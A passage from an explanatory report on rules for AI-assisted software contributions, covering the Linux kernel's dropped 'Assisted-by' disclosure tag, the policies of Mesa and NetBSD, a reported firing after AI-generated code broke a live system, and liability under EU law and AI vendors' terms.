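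The original version of the policy also asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model. By July, at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, according to a message from Corbet (2026) to the kernel's developers. Corbet was circulating a proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that model names gave software companies free advertising. Koolstra (2026) argued on the mailing list that reviewers needed to know what a contributor had used the model for, more than whether they had used one. When another developer complained that not everyone followed the rule, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, answered, "Then let's move to get people to follow it."

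In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in the run-up to version 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. If AI had helped with 40% of the commits, it would have helped with a third of the untagged ones, so a maintainer could infer very little from a missing tag.

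Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, replied that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected any restriction on tools and wanted developers to understand their code however they produced it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, expected the removal to go ahead, and the current kernel documentation no longer has an attribution section.

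Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, not in the permanent changelog. LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether they came from AI-written code. This does make it harder to calculate a risk ratio, but the tag was already a poor basis for one because so many contributors left it out. Accountability doesn't change, because it depended on the sign-off, not the tag.

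### Projects with other rules, and their effects

Other projects have different rules. Mesa, which makes graphics software, requires submitters to understand any generated code they send in, and NetBSD, another operating system, bans AI-written code, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put the Onus on Humans* (2026). Under its guidelines as adopted in 2024, NetBSD presumes that such code is "tainted", meaning that its copyright status is doubtful, and allows it only with prior written approval from the core team.

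A ban spares maintainers from judging whether a stranger understands a change, and it reduces the legal risk. But NetBSD can't reliably detect violations, because detectors often mistake human-written commits for AI-written ones. The ban therefore depends on contributors' honesty, as the kernel's tag did. Mesa's rule is easier to enforce in one respect, because a reviewer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, though this takes time.

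Most software projects with AI policies don't ban AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects it examined. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Evidence on the effects of these policies is thin. Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review, but those projects may have been better organised to begin with. The growing pressure from AI-generated contributions that leads to stricter rules may also hurt newcomers. In a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated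 it would otherwise have been. They link this to that pressure and don't isolate the effect of any policy.

### A dismissal at an Indian start-up

In February 2026 an Indian AI start-up reportedly fired a developer whose AI-generated code had caused a major failure in its live system. The details are uncertain because the summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* was written by an AI model and names neither the company nor the developer. According to the summary, the company had strongly encouraged the use of AI coding tools, the developer was working to tight deadlines, oversight was insufficient, and the code was harder to debug.

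If this is accurate, the dismissal is close to the opposite of a blameless postmortem. The encouragement, deadlines and weak oversight are all contributing factors, and the company controlled all three. Dismissing the developer changes none of them, so the next developer will work with the same tools under the same pressure. It also removes the person who knew the agent's instructions and which checks had been skipped. Colleagues may start hiding their use of AI.

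The rule that whoever submits code answers for it doesn't by itself justify the developer's dismissal. It requires the developer to explain the failure and help repair it, which is difficult for someone who no longer works there.

A company can hold a blameless postmortem and still discipline a developer in some cases. The postmortem assumes good intentions, and that assumption would be wrong if the developer had knowingly bypassed a required review or lied about the tests. The company could reasonably handle that through a separate process. The summary mentions no such conduct, but it is too short to rule it out.

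### Liability in EU law and vendors' terms

Legal liability mostly falls on companies, and EU law makes little distinction between code written by a person and code written by a model. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as phone apps and smart locks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. Most of the act's other duties, including secure design, apply from 11 December 2027.

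These deadlines make a named owner and a good record more valuable. A manufacturer will struggle to describe a vulnerability within 72 hours if an agent wrote the code and nobody on the staff understands it. The act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source products they aren't responsible for.

The new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to products placed on the market earlier. Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that a developer carefully reviewed the model's code.

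The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Customers whom the shop wrongly refused a discount would have to rely on other law, and so would PocketOS, because it used its lost database for business. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include session transcripts and review records.

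A company that pays compensation may hope to recover the money from the vendor of the coding tool, but under standard contracts it often has little chance. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms, individual users outside Europe had to check the model's output before using it, with human review where appropriate. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Business customers have separate contracts, and large customers may be able to negotiate better protection.
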